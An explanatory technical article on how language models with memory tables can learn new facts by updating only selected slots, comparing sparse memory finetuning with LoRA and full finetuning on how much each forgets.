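# Updating selected memory slots in language models: continual learning, knowledge editing and removal

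## Memory tables and why ordinary finetuning forgets

A language model stores what it learned in training in its numerical parameters, which usually stay fixed after release. Facts later change, and developers discover errors or dangerous material in what the model learned. They can train the model further on new text, which is called finetuning, but this tends to damage what the model knew before. This damage is called catastrophic forgetting.

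Some recent models store part of their parameters in a memory table, a large array of trainable vectors. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model reads only a few of these vectors. Each entry in the table is called a slot, and the parameters outside the table are called the backbone. If a developer could add new knowledge by changing only a few chosen slots, the change would not affect most inputs. Since late 2025, several groups have tested how far this is true and whether facts stored this way are easier to correct or delete.

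### Why further training damages old knowledge

Full finetuning trains every parameter. For each batch of new text, the optimiser moves each weight slightly in the direction that makes that text more probable, without accounting for older knowledge. Because the model uses the same weights for other inputs, a step that raises the probability of one new fact also changes its responses to unrelated text. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) attribute forgetting to this sharing, because developers keep optimising the same parameters throughout a model's life and the updates interfere with each other unless training covers all the tasks at once. Replay, which mixes old data into the new training data, reduces forgetting, but the amount of old data to replay grows as the model learns more. Current models also go through several rounds of pretraining,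 post-training and alignment, and replay has to preserve what the model learned in each.

LoRA is the usual way to finetune a model while training fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a square matrix with 2,048 rows, a LoRA of rank 32 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. This makes it small to store but doesn't make its effect small. Every input $x$ now produces $Wx + BAx$, and the added term vanishes only for inputs that $A$ maps to zero. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) attributes the problem to the lack of an address for each fact, which means that making one fact likelier changes directions in the weights that unrelated text also uses. When Li trained a LoRA on a single personal fact, the model's internal state changed at every layer and every position of the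 test sentence, and also changed on "The capital of France is".

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives the bookkeeping for this. Let $X$ be what some old text feeds into a layer with weights $W$, and let a prime mark the values after an update. Then

$$X'W' - XW = X(W' - W) + (X' - X)W'.$$

The first term comes from the layer's own changed weights and the second from changed inputs from the layers below. LoRA and full finetuning produce both terms in the layers they change. Because of the second term, freezing a layer does not keep its output fixed if any layer below it changes.

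### Memory layers

A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, developed the version that most later work on sparse updates builds on. They reasoned that much of what a model must learn consists of simple associations, such as birthdays and capital cities, and that a lookup can handle these with less computation than a stack of matrix multiplications.

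The layer holds $N$ slots. Each slot has a key, a vector for finding it, and a value, the vector that it contributes when a token reads it. For a token whose current internal vector is $x$, the lookup runs as follows:

$$q = q(x), \qquad I = \mathrm{TopK}(Kq,\, k), \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(K_I q), \qquad y = sV_I$$

First a learned projection turns $x$ into a query $q$. The layer compares the query with the keys $K$ by inner product and retains the $k$ slots with the highest scores, the set $I$. A softmax converts those $k$ scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $y$ is the sum of the chosen values under these weights. A gate then scales the result:

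$$\text{output} = \bigl(y \odot \mathrm{silu}(x^\top W_1)\bigr)^\top W_2$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\mathrm{silu}(a) = a \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$, so the token's own vector determines how much of each retrieved component passes through. The lookup resembles attention, except that attention computes its keys and values from the current text, whereas here both are trainable parameters that persist between inputs.

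Comparing a query with a million keys for every token would take too much computation. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced *product keys*, a method that splits the query in two and compares each half with its own list of half-keys. A table of about a million slots needs only 1,024 half-keys per list, because each pair of half-keys, one from each list, forms a full key. A full key's score is the sum of its two half-key scores, so the best $k$ full keys can always be found among the pairs formed from the best $k$ half-keys in each list.

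Lin and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers. They replaced the feed-forward layer in layer 12 with a lookup into a table of one million slots, each holding a value of 1,024 numbers, for a total of about a billion parameters. Four heads search the table in parallel with separate queries, and each reads 32 slots per token. Each head therefore uses 32,768 numbers from the table per token, whereas the old feed-forward layer used about 50 million weights. Berges and colleagues had earlier pretrained models with much larger tables, the largest with 64 million slots and 128 billion parameters on a 1.3-billion-parameter backbone. On factual questions, that model came close to a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times the computation.

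### N-gram memories

The second family, n-gram memories, finds slots from the last few tokens of the text and has no keys. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) presented DeepSeek's design, Engram. They argue that transformers waste depth on rebuilding fixed phrases. In an earlier probing study that they reproduce, a model needed about six layers to get from the token "Wales" to the person "Diana, Princess of Wales", which a table could supply immediately.

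At the token "Wales" in that phrase, the memory takes the 2-gram "of Wales" and the 3-gram "Princess of Wales". A hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic on the token numbers, converts each n-gram into a row number. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows some 16 billion different 2-grams and far more 3-grams, so many n-grams have to share a row. To limit the confusion, the design uses several hash functions, or heads, each with a table of its own; two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in the others. With $\varphi_{n,j}$ for the hash of head $j$ and $E_{n,j}$ for its table, the lookup at position $t$ is

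$$z_{n,j} = \varphi_{n,j}(x_{t-n+1}, \dots, x_t), \qquad e_t = \bigl[\,E_{n,j}[z_{n,j}]\ \text{for all } n, j\,\bigr]$$

where the brackets around the second expression mean that the layer joins all the fetched rows end to end. Those rows are the same whatever the rest of the text says, so a gate compares them with the hidden state $h_t$, the vector in which the backbone carries its running interpretation of the context:

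$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)^\top\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_t W_V e_t$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length, $d$ is the width of the hidden state, and $\sigma$ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. If the fetched material fits the context badly, because of a collision or because the phrase has two meanings, $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and little of the material gets through. The last step adds the result to the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and writes to.

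Implementations differ in the details. Cheng and colleagues first merge tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple" with a leading space, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. They also pass the gated result through a short convolution over neighbouring positions. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) gives equations for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that include such a convolution too. Meituan's simpler variant, described in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), averages the projected rows into the ordinary token embedding at the bottom of the network, without a gate.

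### Learned and hashed addresses

For updating a table, the main difference between the two families is how they select slots. A memory layer selects them using a query computed from a hidden state that already reflects the preceding text. Different phrasings of a question can therefore lead to the same slots, and a word can lead to different slots depending on its context. Finding out which slots the model reads for a sentence requires running it up to that layer.

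In an n-gram memory the token sequence settles the matter in advance. As Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, point out, the same n-gram reads the same vector in every input, while a rephrasing may read others. "The employer of Alex" ends in the 2-gram "of Alex", and "Where does Alex" ends in "does Alex". A fact written only into the rows for the first phrase has no direct route into an answer to the second. On the other hand, a developer can list every document in a corpus that would read a given row without running the model at all. (Developers chose hashing for a more mundane reason. Because the row numbers are available before the computation starts, the system can fetch rows from ordinary computer memory while the graphics processors are still busy with earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues moved a table of 100 billion parameters off the processors this way and lost less than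 3% of speed.)

Hashing also fixes which slots a given text reads, whereas with learned addresses, retraining the keys or any layer below the lookup can change them. Updating only the values in a single memory layer avoids this, because the query is computed before the layer reads any values. In the larger models of Berges and colleagues, however, three layers share one table, so a new value read in the first layer can change the queries in the next two.

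### Released models with memory tables

Released models began to include large n-gram memories in 2026. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a backbone of 552 billion parameters with another 196 billion in two Engram modules, and the company has published the weights. The Qwen Team's report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), lists 125 billion parameters for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, plus 51 billion in n-gram tables, all attached at layer 2. The team also tried attaching the tables at deeper layers and splitting them across two layers, but found no consistent benefit. Meituan's open model LongCat-Flash-Lite has 68.5 billion parameters, over 30 billion of them in n-gram embeddings. Meta has released code for memory layers with learned keys, and the experiments on updating these layers use research models such as the one Lin and colleagues trained. The row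 counts given below for the two larger models come from *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), a study of how to compress their tables.

| | Test model of Lin and colleagues | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing | learned keys | hashed 2- and 3-grams | hashed 2-, 3- and 4-grams |
| Backbone parameters | about 1.3 billion | 125 billion | 552 billion |
| Table parameters | about 1 billion | 51 billion | 196 billion |
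| Slots | about 1 million | 320,001,536 | 768,022,850 |
| Numbers per slot | 1,024 | 160 | 256 |
| Slots read per token | up to 128 | 16 | 48 |
| Position of the lookup | layer 12 of 22 | layer 2 | layers 2 and 15 |

The columns refer to different kinds of slot. In the test model, a slot holds a full-width value that the layer can weight individually. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a slot is a row that makes up one sixteenth of what the model fetches at a position, and each n-gram's content is spread over eight rows.

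The tables hold much of these models' knowledge. *Let the Gate Decide* set every row to zero and tested the models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 points, about 70% of its accuracy, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost 12.9 points, about a third. Losses on three other benchmarks were smaller, between 4.5 and 14.4 points. The test is imprecise because the backbone was trained with the table and may perform worse without it for reasons other than missing facts. Still, Qwen kept about two thirds of its score with the table empty, so a good share of its factual knowledge must be in the backbone, which edits to the slots can't change.

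### What a slot update leaves unchanged

In Wu's equation, training only table rows makes the first term zero in every backbone layer, because no weight there changes. The second term can arise only where the table feeds into the network, so it is also zero for an input that reads no rewritten row. Every layer's output for that input then stays exactly the same, which LoRA cannot guarantee. The same argument covers memory layers if only their values change. If an input does read a rewritten row, its output can change, and attention can carry the change from that position to all later ones.

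This guarantee is less useful when many inputs share the rewritten slots. Some n-grams, such as "of the", appear in almost any English document. Similarly, Lin and colleagues suspect that some slots in memory layers serve general purposes, such as predicting syntax. An update can also touch many more slots than a single read. In Lin and colleagues' fact-learning experiment, a batch holds 64 sequences of up to 64 tokens, and each token reads 32 slots with each of four heads, for up to 524,288 reads from a table of a million slots. Many of those reads fall on the same slots because the sequences all paraphrase one fact. Even so, forgetting returned when they trained every slot that a batch had read. Their method, sparse memory finetuning, therefore trains only the slots that new data reads often and other data reads rarely.

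## Choosing which slots to update

When a model processes a batch of text about one fact, it also reads many slots that have little to do with that fact. *continual learning problem*, a blog post about the method of Lin and colleagues, gives the example of a model that reads slots 53, 6111 and 9235 after the words "Barack Obama was". Some of these slots may store something about Obama, while others may only help predict which words tend to follow "was". Changing one of the "was" slots can affect almost any page of English, while the effects of changing an Obama slot are mostly limited to text about Obama.

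A slot is specific to a batch if the model reads it often when processing the batch and seldom when processing other text. Counting reads in the batch alone does not identify such slots, because the model may well read the "was" slot even more often. Specificity also depends on which other text is used. A slot for Latin drug names would look specific if the other text were newspaper articles, but ordinary if it were medical journals. The developer therefore has to choose a background corpus, meaning text whose slot use represents the knowledge to be preserved.

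Search engines solve a similar problem with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It scores a word higher the more often it occurs in a document and lower the more other documents contain it, so "the" scores close to zero. Lin and colleagues use the same score, treating slots as words and training batches as documents.

### Counting, ranking and masking

Before training, Lin and colleagues ran their model on 1,000 random batches from DCLM, a corpus of general pretraining text, and recorded which slots each batch read. Because training changes only the values in a single memory layer, these background counts stay valid, and the developer can store them with the model. Each training step then has four parts:

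1. Count the reads $c(i)$ of every slot $i$ over all tokens and heads in the batch.
2. Give each slot a score.
3. Keep the $t$ slots with the highest scores.
4. Update the values of those slots and leave all other parameters alone.

If $B$ is the set of background batches and $n(i)$ is the number of them that read slot $i$ at least once, the slot score is

$$\mathrm{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

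The fraction on the left is the slot's share of all reads in the batch. With 1,000 background batches, the logarithm is 6.9 for a slot that none of them read. It is zero for a slot that all of them read, so that slot scores zero however often the new batch reads it.

In the fact-learning experiment, the researchers turned 1,000 TriviaQA questions into statements and filled each batch with paraphrases of one statement. They left reads at padding positions, the filler that brings short sequences up to a common length, out of the counts. Setting $t = 500$, or 0.05% of the table, was enough for the best performance. For Wikipedia passages, where a batch carries more information, they used $t = 10{,}000$, or 1%.

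Because the method ranks slots separately for each batch, it does not need to know where one task ends and another begins. It limits how many slots change in each step, but not the total over training. Training on 1,000 facts, with 500 slots for each, could change half of the table if no slot were selected twice.

One line of code restricts the update to the chosen slots:

```
mem = mem * trainable_mask + mem.detach() - (mem * trainable_mask).detach()
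```

Here `mem` is the table of values, and `trainable_mask` contains a 1 for each chosen slot and a 0 for every other slot. `detach()` returns the same numbers, but the software treats them as constants when it computes gradients. If a number in the table is 0.7, the line gives 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 when its slot is chosen and 0 + 0.7 − 0 when it isn't. The result is 0.7 either way, so the unchosen slots still contribute to the model's predictions as before. Only the first term is not treated as a constant, and its derivative is 1 for a chosen slot and 0 for any other, so only the top $t$ slots receive a gradient.

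The layer finds its slots without using the values, so it can count the reads and build the mask before it fetches any values. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the mask later. It computes the gradient for the whole value table, then sets the unwanted rows of the gradient to zero before the optimiser uses it.

### A worked example

Suppose that a batch makes 10,000 reads. It reads slot A 40 times, and slot A occurs in 9 of the 1,000 background batches. It reads slot B 300 times, and slot B occurs in 980 of them. A ranking by raw counts would put B far ahead. The TF-IDF scores, with natural logarithms, are

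$$A:\ \frac{40}{10{,}000}\cdot\log\frac{1001}{10} \approx 0.0184 \qquad\qquad B:\ \frac{300}{10{,}000}\cdot\log\frac{1001}{981} \approx 0.0006$$

so A wins about thirtyfold. B's logarithm is so small that even a slot that the batch reads just once would beat it, provided that no background batch reads that slot (0.0007).

The background count $n(i)$ is crude, because a background batch adds one to it whether it reads the slot once or a thousand times. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, propose a score that compares how heavily the new batch and the background use a slot. Let $p(i)$ be the slot's share of reads in the batch and $q(i)$ its share of all reads in the background corpus. The score is then

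$$s_{\mathrm{KL}}(i) = p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)+\varepsilon}{q(i)+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the fraction well defined. Summed over all slots, and leaving $\varepsilon$ aside, these scores give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the batch reads a slot less than the background does, the score is negative.

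Suppose slot A accounts for 0.00001 of all background reads and slot B for 0.02. The KL scores are $0.004 \cdot \log 400 \approx 0.024$ for A and $0.03 \cdot \log 1.5 \approx 0.012$ for B.

| | Slot A | Slot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads in the batch of 10,000 | 40 | 300 |
| Background batches that read it, of 1,000 | 9 | 980 |
| TF-IDF score | 0.0184 | 0.0006 |
| Share of background reads | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
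| KL score | 0.024 | 0.012 |

A still scores higher than B, but only by a factor of two. The KL score penalises heavily read slots far less than TF-IDF does because it compares B's reads with B's own usual rate, and B is read one and a half times as often as usual in this batch. B would overtake A at about 380 reads. Under TF-IDF, B would need more than 9,000 of the 10,000 reads. That is impossible in the layers that Gupta and colleagues built, because each head reads 16 different slots for each token, so no slot can account for more than a sixteenth of the reads.

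The choice of background statistic can reverse the ranking. An earlier KL score by Goyal and colleagues derives $q(i)$ from the number of background batches that read the slot, with one added to every count. If these counts add up to five million over the whole table, slot A scores 0.030 and slot B scores 0.151, about five times as much. The batch count stops rising once nearly every background batch reads a slot, so it greatly understates how often the busiest slots are read. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by counting individual reads in both the new data and the background data.

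### What the two scores do in practice

Gupta and colleagues compared the scores on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It has no memory table, so they added memory layers with 16,384 slots each beside three of its feed-forward layers and first trained these on chat responses. They then trained on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and updated 512 slots per layer at each step. They measured forgetting with TriviaQA and with perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. They scaled the memory layers' output by a fixed factor in one version and by a factor learned during the medical training in another.

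| | MedMCQA accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Fixed factor, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Fixed factor, KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Learned factor, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 13.46 | 24.5% |
| Learned factor, KL | 37.8% | 13.14 | 22.3% |

With the fixed factor, the model learned almost nothing under TF-IDF and gained 2.5 points under KL. The most specific slots were apparently not the ones that help with exam questions. Much of what the model needed for those questions, such as how to weigh four options, may depend on slots that it also uses for ordinary text.

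The drawback of KL is less certain. TriviaQA accuracy was lower with KL in both versions, and in a third version where the memory layers replaced the feed-forward layers. But the differences ranged from 0.3 to 2.8 points, and results for the same method often varied by more than a point between random seeds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that KL keeps selecting the same heavily used slots, and that repeated updates damage any facts these slots hold.

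In their setup, the background counts for layers 12 and 18 also become less accurate as training goes on, because new values in the memory layer at layer 6 change the queries at those later layers.

Goyal and colleagues found that the better score depends on the training data. When they trained on TriviaQA, TF-IDF preserved performance on Natural Questions, a set of Google search questions, better than KL did. When they trained on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, KL gave more stable results. They explain the TriviaQA result as a conflict between the training signal and a constraint to stay close to the background distribution, but their method has no such constraint. The KL score only ranks slots, and nothing limits how much training changes the selected ones.

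### How much the ranking contributes

Lin and colleagues tested the parts of their method by removing them one at a time. Training every slot that a batch had read not only brought forgetting back but also taught the model the new facts no better than training the top $t$ did. (When they trained the backbone as well, the damage was much larger. The model's loss on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose to 3.87, compared with less than 1.5 for sparse memory finetuning.)

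They also ranked slots by raw counts, which means dropping the logarithm from the score. At $t = 500$, the model learned the facts about equally well with either ranking but forgot more with raw counts. At $t = 50$, raw counts did clearly worse on both the new facts and the old tasks. This makes sense because the two rankings select increasingly similar sets as $t$ grows, until both include every slot the model read for the batch. When only 50 slots can be selected, each "was" slot takes a place that could have gone to a slot for the fact.

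A larger $t$ has its own drawback, since the method always selects $t$ slots. If only 100 slots are specific to a fact and $t = 500$, the method also selects 400 others, however low they score. Lin and colleagues suggest adapting $t$ to the input but did not try it.

The last of these tests varied the background corpus, replacing DCLM with either TriviaQA, which supplied the new facts, or Natural Questions, which was one of the tests of forgetting. With TriviaQA, the model learned slightly less and forgot considerably more than with DCLM. A TriviaQA background lowers the ranking of slots that trivia questions share, some of which may help in learning the new facts, and it does little to protect slots that matter mainly for other kinds of text. Natural Questions worked about as well as DCLM. A developer can therefore use a general sample of pretraining text without knowing in advance which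 ability will be tested.

Using Natural Questions as the background data protected performance on Natural Questions no better than using DCLM, which is perhaps surprising. Lin and colleagues point out that the score protects slots that many of these questions use, whereas an old fact may depend on slots that only one question uses. If one background batch in 1,000 reads a slot, the logarithm in its score is 6.2, compared with 6.9 if none do, so the score is only 10% lower. TF-IDF therefore protects common knowledge but gives obscure facts very little protection. Lin and colleagues propose giving more weight to any nonzero background count, which would protect obscure facts better but leave fewer slots free for new ones.

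### Why the optimiser matters

A slot with a gradient of zero can still change, depending on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times a learning rate, so a zero gradient means no change. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, computes each step from running averages of each parameter's gradients and their squares, so past gradients can still move a slot whose current gradient is zero. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at every step.

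These features can change slots that the mask excludes. Momentum, the running average of gradients, can keep updating a slot for about ten steps after it drops out of the top $t$. Weight decay shrinks even slots that no batch has selected. With a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0005, it would shrink every value in the table by about 5% over 1,000 steps. *SparseAdam*, a version of Adam in the PyTorch software library, avoids the momentum problem by skipping parameters whose gradient is zero. Gupta and colleagues masked the gradients but trained with AdamW, so slots outside the current selection may have kept changing unless their code also blocked the optimiser's updates.

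AdamW also changes how far the chosen slots move. It divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, and as Wu points out, noise can then move a table row even if its average gradient is zero. In memory layers, this also removes useful information about how strongly tokens read each slot. The layer's output is a weighted sum of values, so a slot's gradient is proportional to the weight with which tokens read it. SGD therefore moves a slot read with a weight of 0.01 far less than one read with a weight of 0.5, whereas AdamW largely evens out the difference. The slot score cannot make up for this, because it counts both as one read.

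Lin and colleagues first used AdamW for all methods, and sparse memory finetuning forgot less than LoRA and full finetuning. Switching sparse memory finetuning to SGD reduced forgetting further. According to the blog post, the model could learn as much with SGD as with AdamW if the learning rate was very high, at 2 or even 10. LoRA and full finetuning also forgot less with SGD, but they learned less too, so Lin and colleagues kept AdamW for them.

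They did not test which feature of AdamW causes the additional forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces forgetting in ordinary language models to a similar combination, in which Adam's rescaling of small gradients damages the output vectors of tokens that the new data rarely contains. In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026), protecting the optimiser's running averages reduced forgetting by about one point under SGD with momentum and by 1.5 to 1.9 points under Adam. The paper describes that comparison as only suggestive, because the two optimisers differ in several ways.

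### The slots that a question shares with its paraphrases

The ranking uses only the training text, but the model is tested on a question that was not in the batch. A slot can be highly specific to the wording of the paraphrases and still be useless if the model doesn't read it when answering the question.

To see how many slots are useful, Lin and colleagues counted those that the model reads both for every paraphrase of a fact and when it answers the question about it. This "core set" typically contained 100 to 500 slots. By comparison, the model makes 128 reads for a single token and reads between 1,000 and 100,000 different slots for a batch.

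They then looked for the smallest $t$ that let the model learn to answer the question, and gave three examples. The core set for the length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban had 477 slots, and training 25 slots per batch was enough. The core set for the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* had 169 slots, and 25 per batch was again enough. The core set for the first American-born winner of golf's British Open had 193 slots, and the model needed 100 per batch. Fewer than 25 might have been enough for the first two facts, because 25 was the smallest $t$ they tried in their main comparison of settings.

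These numbers help to explain why $t = 500$ works well and why $t = 50$ depends on a good ranking. The model needs only some of the slots that a question shares with its paraphrases to be among the top $t$. Lin and colleagues compared the core set with the top 100 slots by shading each token of the printed sentences according to how many slots of each kind it reads. The two patterns mostly agree, and both often concentrate where a name begins or ends. This is encouraging, but Lin and colleagues do not report what fraction of the core set the ranking finds across the 1,000 facts, which would be a much stronger test.

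### When a new fact needs common slots

Choosing slots is harder than in the earlier examples when a new fact concerns something that ordinary text mentions often, such as the appointment of a new French prime minister. To answer "Who is the prime minister of France?", the model will probably read slots that it also uses for much other text about France. Suppose one of these slots is read in 300 of the 1,000 background batches. Its logarithm is then 1.2, compared with 4.6 for slot A in the worked example, so the model has to read it almost four times as often as slot A in the new batch for it to get the same score.

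If $t$ is large, this slot may still be chosen, and updating it then also changes how the model handles other text about France. If $t$ is small, the slot is not chosen, and the model can learn the fact only if it also reads more specific slots when processing the question, such as ones that respond to "prime minister" and "France" together. A memory layer could have such slots, because its queries depend on context. Lin and colleagues report averages over all their facts and do not say whether facts about common subjects are harder to learn or cause more forgetting.

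The conflict is clearer in n-gram memories, where the wording determines the slots. In the design that Li tested, each phrase maps to about 16 rows, and the developer can only choose which phrases to write to and how strongly. In his first experiments on n-gram tables, Wu trained every row looked up for a task's text, without ranking them. Cai and colleagues instead penalise changes to common n-grams.

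Wu's later work, *Delta N-gram*, shows what happens when common rows are left out. The method trains a small network, the writer, to compute new row contents directly from a text. In an early version with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the writer stored two facts one after the other in each of 16 test cases. After the second write, the model had lost two of the 16 older answers. Wu then restored the earlier contents of the ten rows that belong to the fixed wording of the question. Both lost answers came back, but the number of correct new answers fell from 12 to 2. TF-IDF would lower the scores of these rows if the background contained questions with the same wording. Most of the new answers depended on these rows, although a writer trained without access to them might have learned to use others.

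Wu found the same conflict in a released model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The writer processed 35,000 word-inflection exercises, each containing "Input:" followed by a line break. Unrelated maths prompts ended with "Solution:" and a line break, so the model read the same eight rows for the colon and line break in both. The changes to those rows grew to 4 to 10 times the size of the rows' original contents. At layer 2, where the table feeds into the model, the internal state for the maths prompts changed by 188% of its original size.

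Setting the changes in the eight rows to zero reduced this to 2.9%. For the version of the writer that Wu used here, the resulting table is exactly the one the writer would have produced if it had never touched these rows, so it shows what a strict ranking would have achieved. However, removing these changes also removed a benefit on the maths prompts. The writes had reduced the model's average loss on the correct maths answers from 0.904 to 0.846, and removing the changes raised it back to 0.902.

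Wu has not yet tested whether a limit on the size of each change would keep part of the benefit. He also proposes giving the few busiest rows several slots each and selecting among them by context, so that general and specific content no longer share numbers. A larger hash table would not separate them, because it would only reduce accidental collisions between different phrases.

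## How much less the model forgets

A method that teaches a model almost nothing will do well on any test of forgetting. Researchers therefore score the finetuned model both on the target task it was trained for and on held-out tasks that the new data doesn't cover. With most methods, a higher learning rate raises the target score up to a point but lowers the held-out scores.

This makes single runs hard to compare. Suppose LoRA gains ten points on the target task and loses five elsewhere, while another method gains five and loses one. LoRA at a lower learning rate might also have gained five and lost one. To show that a method forgets less, researchers have to compare runs that learned about the same amount, or run each method at many settings and compare the best results.

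### A thousand facts in sequence

Lin and colleagues taught their models the 1,000 TriviaQA facts one after another. They compared sparse memory finetuning on the model with the memory layer to full finetuning and LoRA on an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same data. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

All three methods reached an F1 above 0.7 on the new facts, and sparse memory finetuning learned the most. F1 on Natural Questions, which measured forgetting, fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory finetuning. The sparse method worked at learning rates of 2 and 5. At the lower rate, the model kept more of its old knowledge and still learned at least as much as it did with the other methods.

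The percentages are relative to a low starting score. In the paper's appendix, runs whose learning rate was too low to have an effect score 0.14 on Natural Questions, so the ordinary model must have started near that score. Full finetuning lowered it to about 0.015 and LoRA to about 0.04. A model this small answers few of these questions even before finetuning, and Lin and colleagues name larger models as a next step.

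Because the main comparison pairs SGD for the memory with AdamW for the ordinary model, the appendix also gives results for the ordinary model with SGD:

| Method (all with SGD) | Learning rate | TriviaQA F1 (new facts) | Natural Questions F1 | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning, no effect | 0.000005 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| Full finetuning | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Full finetuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
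| Full finetuning | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 2 or 5 | above 0.7 | below 0.15 | below 1.5 |

With SGD, LoRA lost about 36% of its Natural Questions score instead of 71%, but it learned only about two thirds as much. No setting of LoRA or full finetuning came close to the sparse method on both measures, so the optimiser does not explain the result.

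The memory model had about a billion more parameters than the ordinary model and scored higher before any finetuning, but it still forgot heavily when Lin and colleagues trained all of its parameters. Restricting the update to a few slots therefore seems to matter more than having the memory table.

### Documents and the hyperparameter sweep

Narrow training data makes any finetuning method more likely to damage a model, and 64 paraphrases of one sentence are unusually narrow. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with richer text. They split the Wikipedia articles cited for 100 SimpleQA questions into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph each. For each chunk, they generated varied study texts with a technique called Active Reading, then took one training step on a batch of these texts before moving to the next chunk.

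Full finetuning and LoRA learned much better from this material than from the paraphrases, and their best settings matched sparse memory finetuning on the 100 questions. They still forgot much more on the held-out tasks. Because the methods learned about equally well, the experiment is useful for comparing how much they forget, though the paper shows the size of the gap only in graphs.

For the trivia facts, Lin and colleagues also tried a range of settings for each method and plotted performance on the new facts against performance on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. They applied LoRA either to all weight matrices or only to those in attention, with three ranks, four scaling factors and three learning rates. They ran the sparse method with six values of $t$, from 25 to 1,000, and two learning rates. The sparse method gave the best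 combinations of learning and retention.

The sweep is thorough for LoRA but thin for full finetuning. Lin and colleagues tried four learning rates for the latter, but any rate above 0.000005 made the model worse on both tests. They left such runs out of the plot, so it shows only two settings for full finetuning.

### Adding a memory to an existing model

Most available models have no memory layer, and pretraining a new model with one is expensive. Gupta and colleagues used the small Qwen model and the medical exam questions to test whether developers can add memory layers after pretraining. In the first stage, the retrofit, they trained only the three new memory layers on 50,000 chat responses. They then trained the selected slots on 60,000 exam questions.

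The memory layers either replaced the original feed-forward layers or ran alongside them. In the second case, the scaling factor started at 0.01, so the model behaved almost like the original at first.

| | MedMCQA accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Memory replaces layer, KL | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
| Memory replaces layer, TF-IDF | 35.5% | 16.50 | 20.7% |
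| Memory beside layer, KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

Replacing the layers failed. The model gained about one point on the exam questions, while perplexity rose by about 26% and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points. This is probably because 50,000 chat responses are too little text to rebuild what the three discarded layers had learned. Gupta and colleagues say the result agrees with a finding by Lin and colleagues that overwriting pretrained layers is too destructive, but Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, so they did not test this.

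Adding the memory beside the layers worked much better. The model gained 2.5 points on the exam with almost no loss on either test of forgetting. LoRA gained 4.6 points but lost 6.3 on TriviaQA, and full finetuning gained 5.4 but lost 9.3. For each point gained on the exam, full finetuning lost 1.7 points on TriviaQA, LoRA lost 1.4 and the added memory lost about 0.2.

These ratios favour the memory, but Gupta and colleagues ran LoRA and full finetuning at only one learning rate each. A LoRA run with a lower learning rate, stopped at a gain of 2.5 points, might have forgotten much less than the reported one. The results therefore show that sparse updates can cause little forgetting, but not that LoRA would forget more after learning the same amount.

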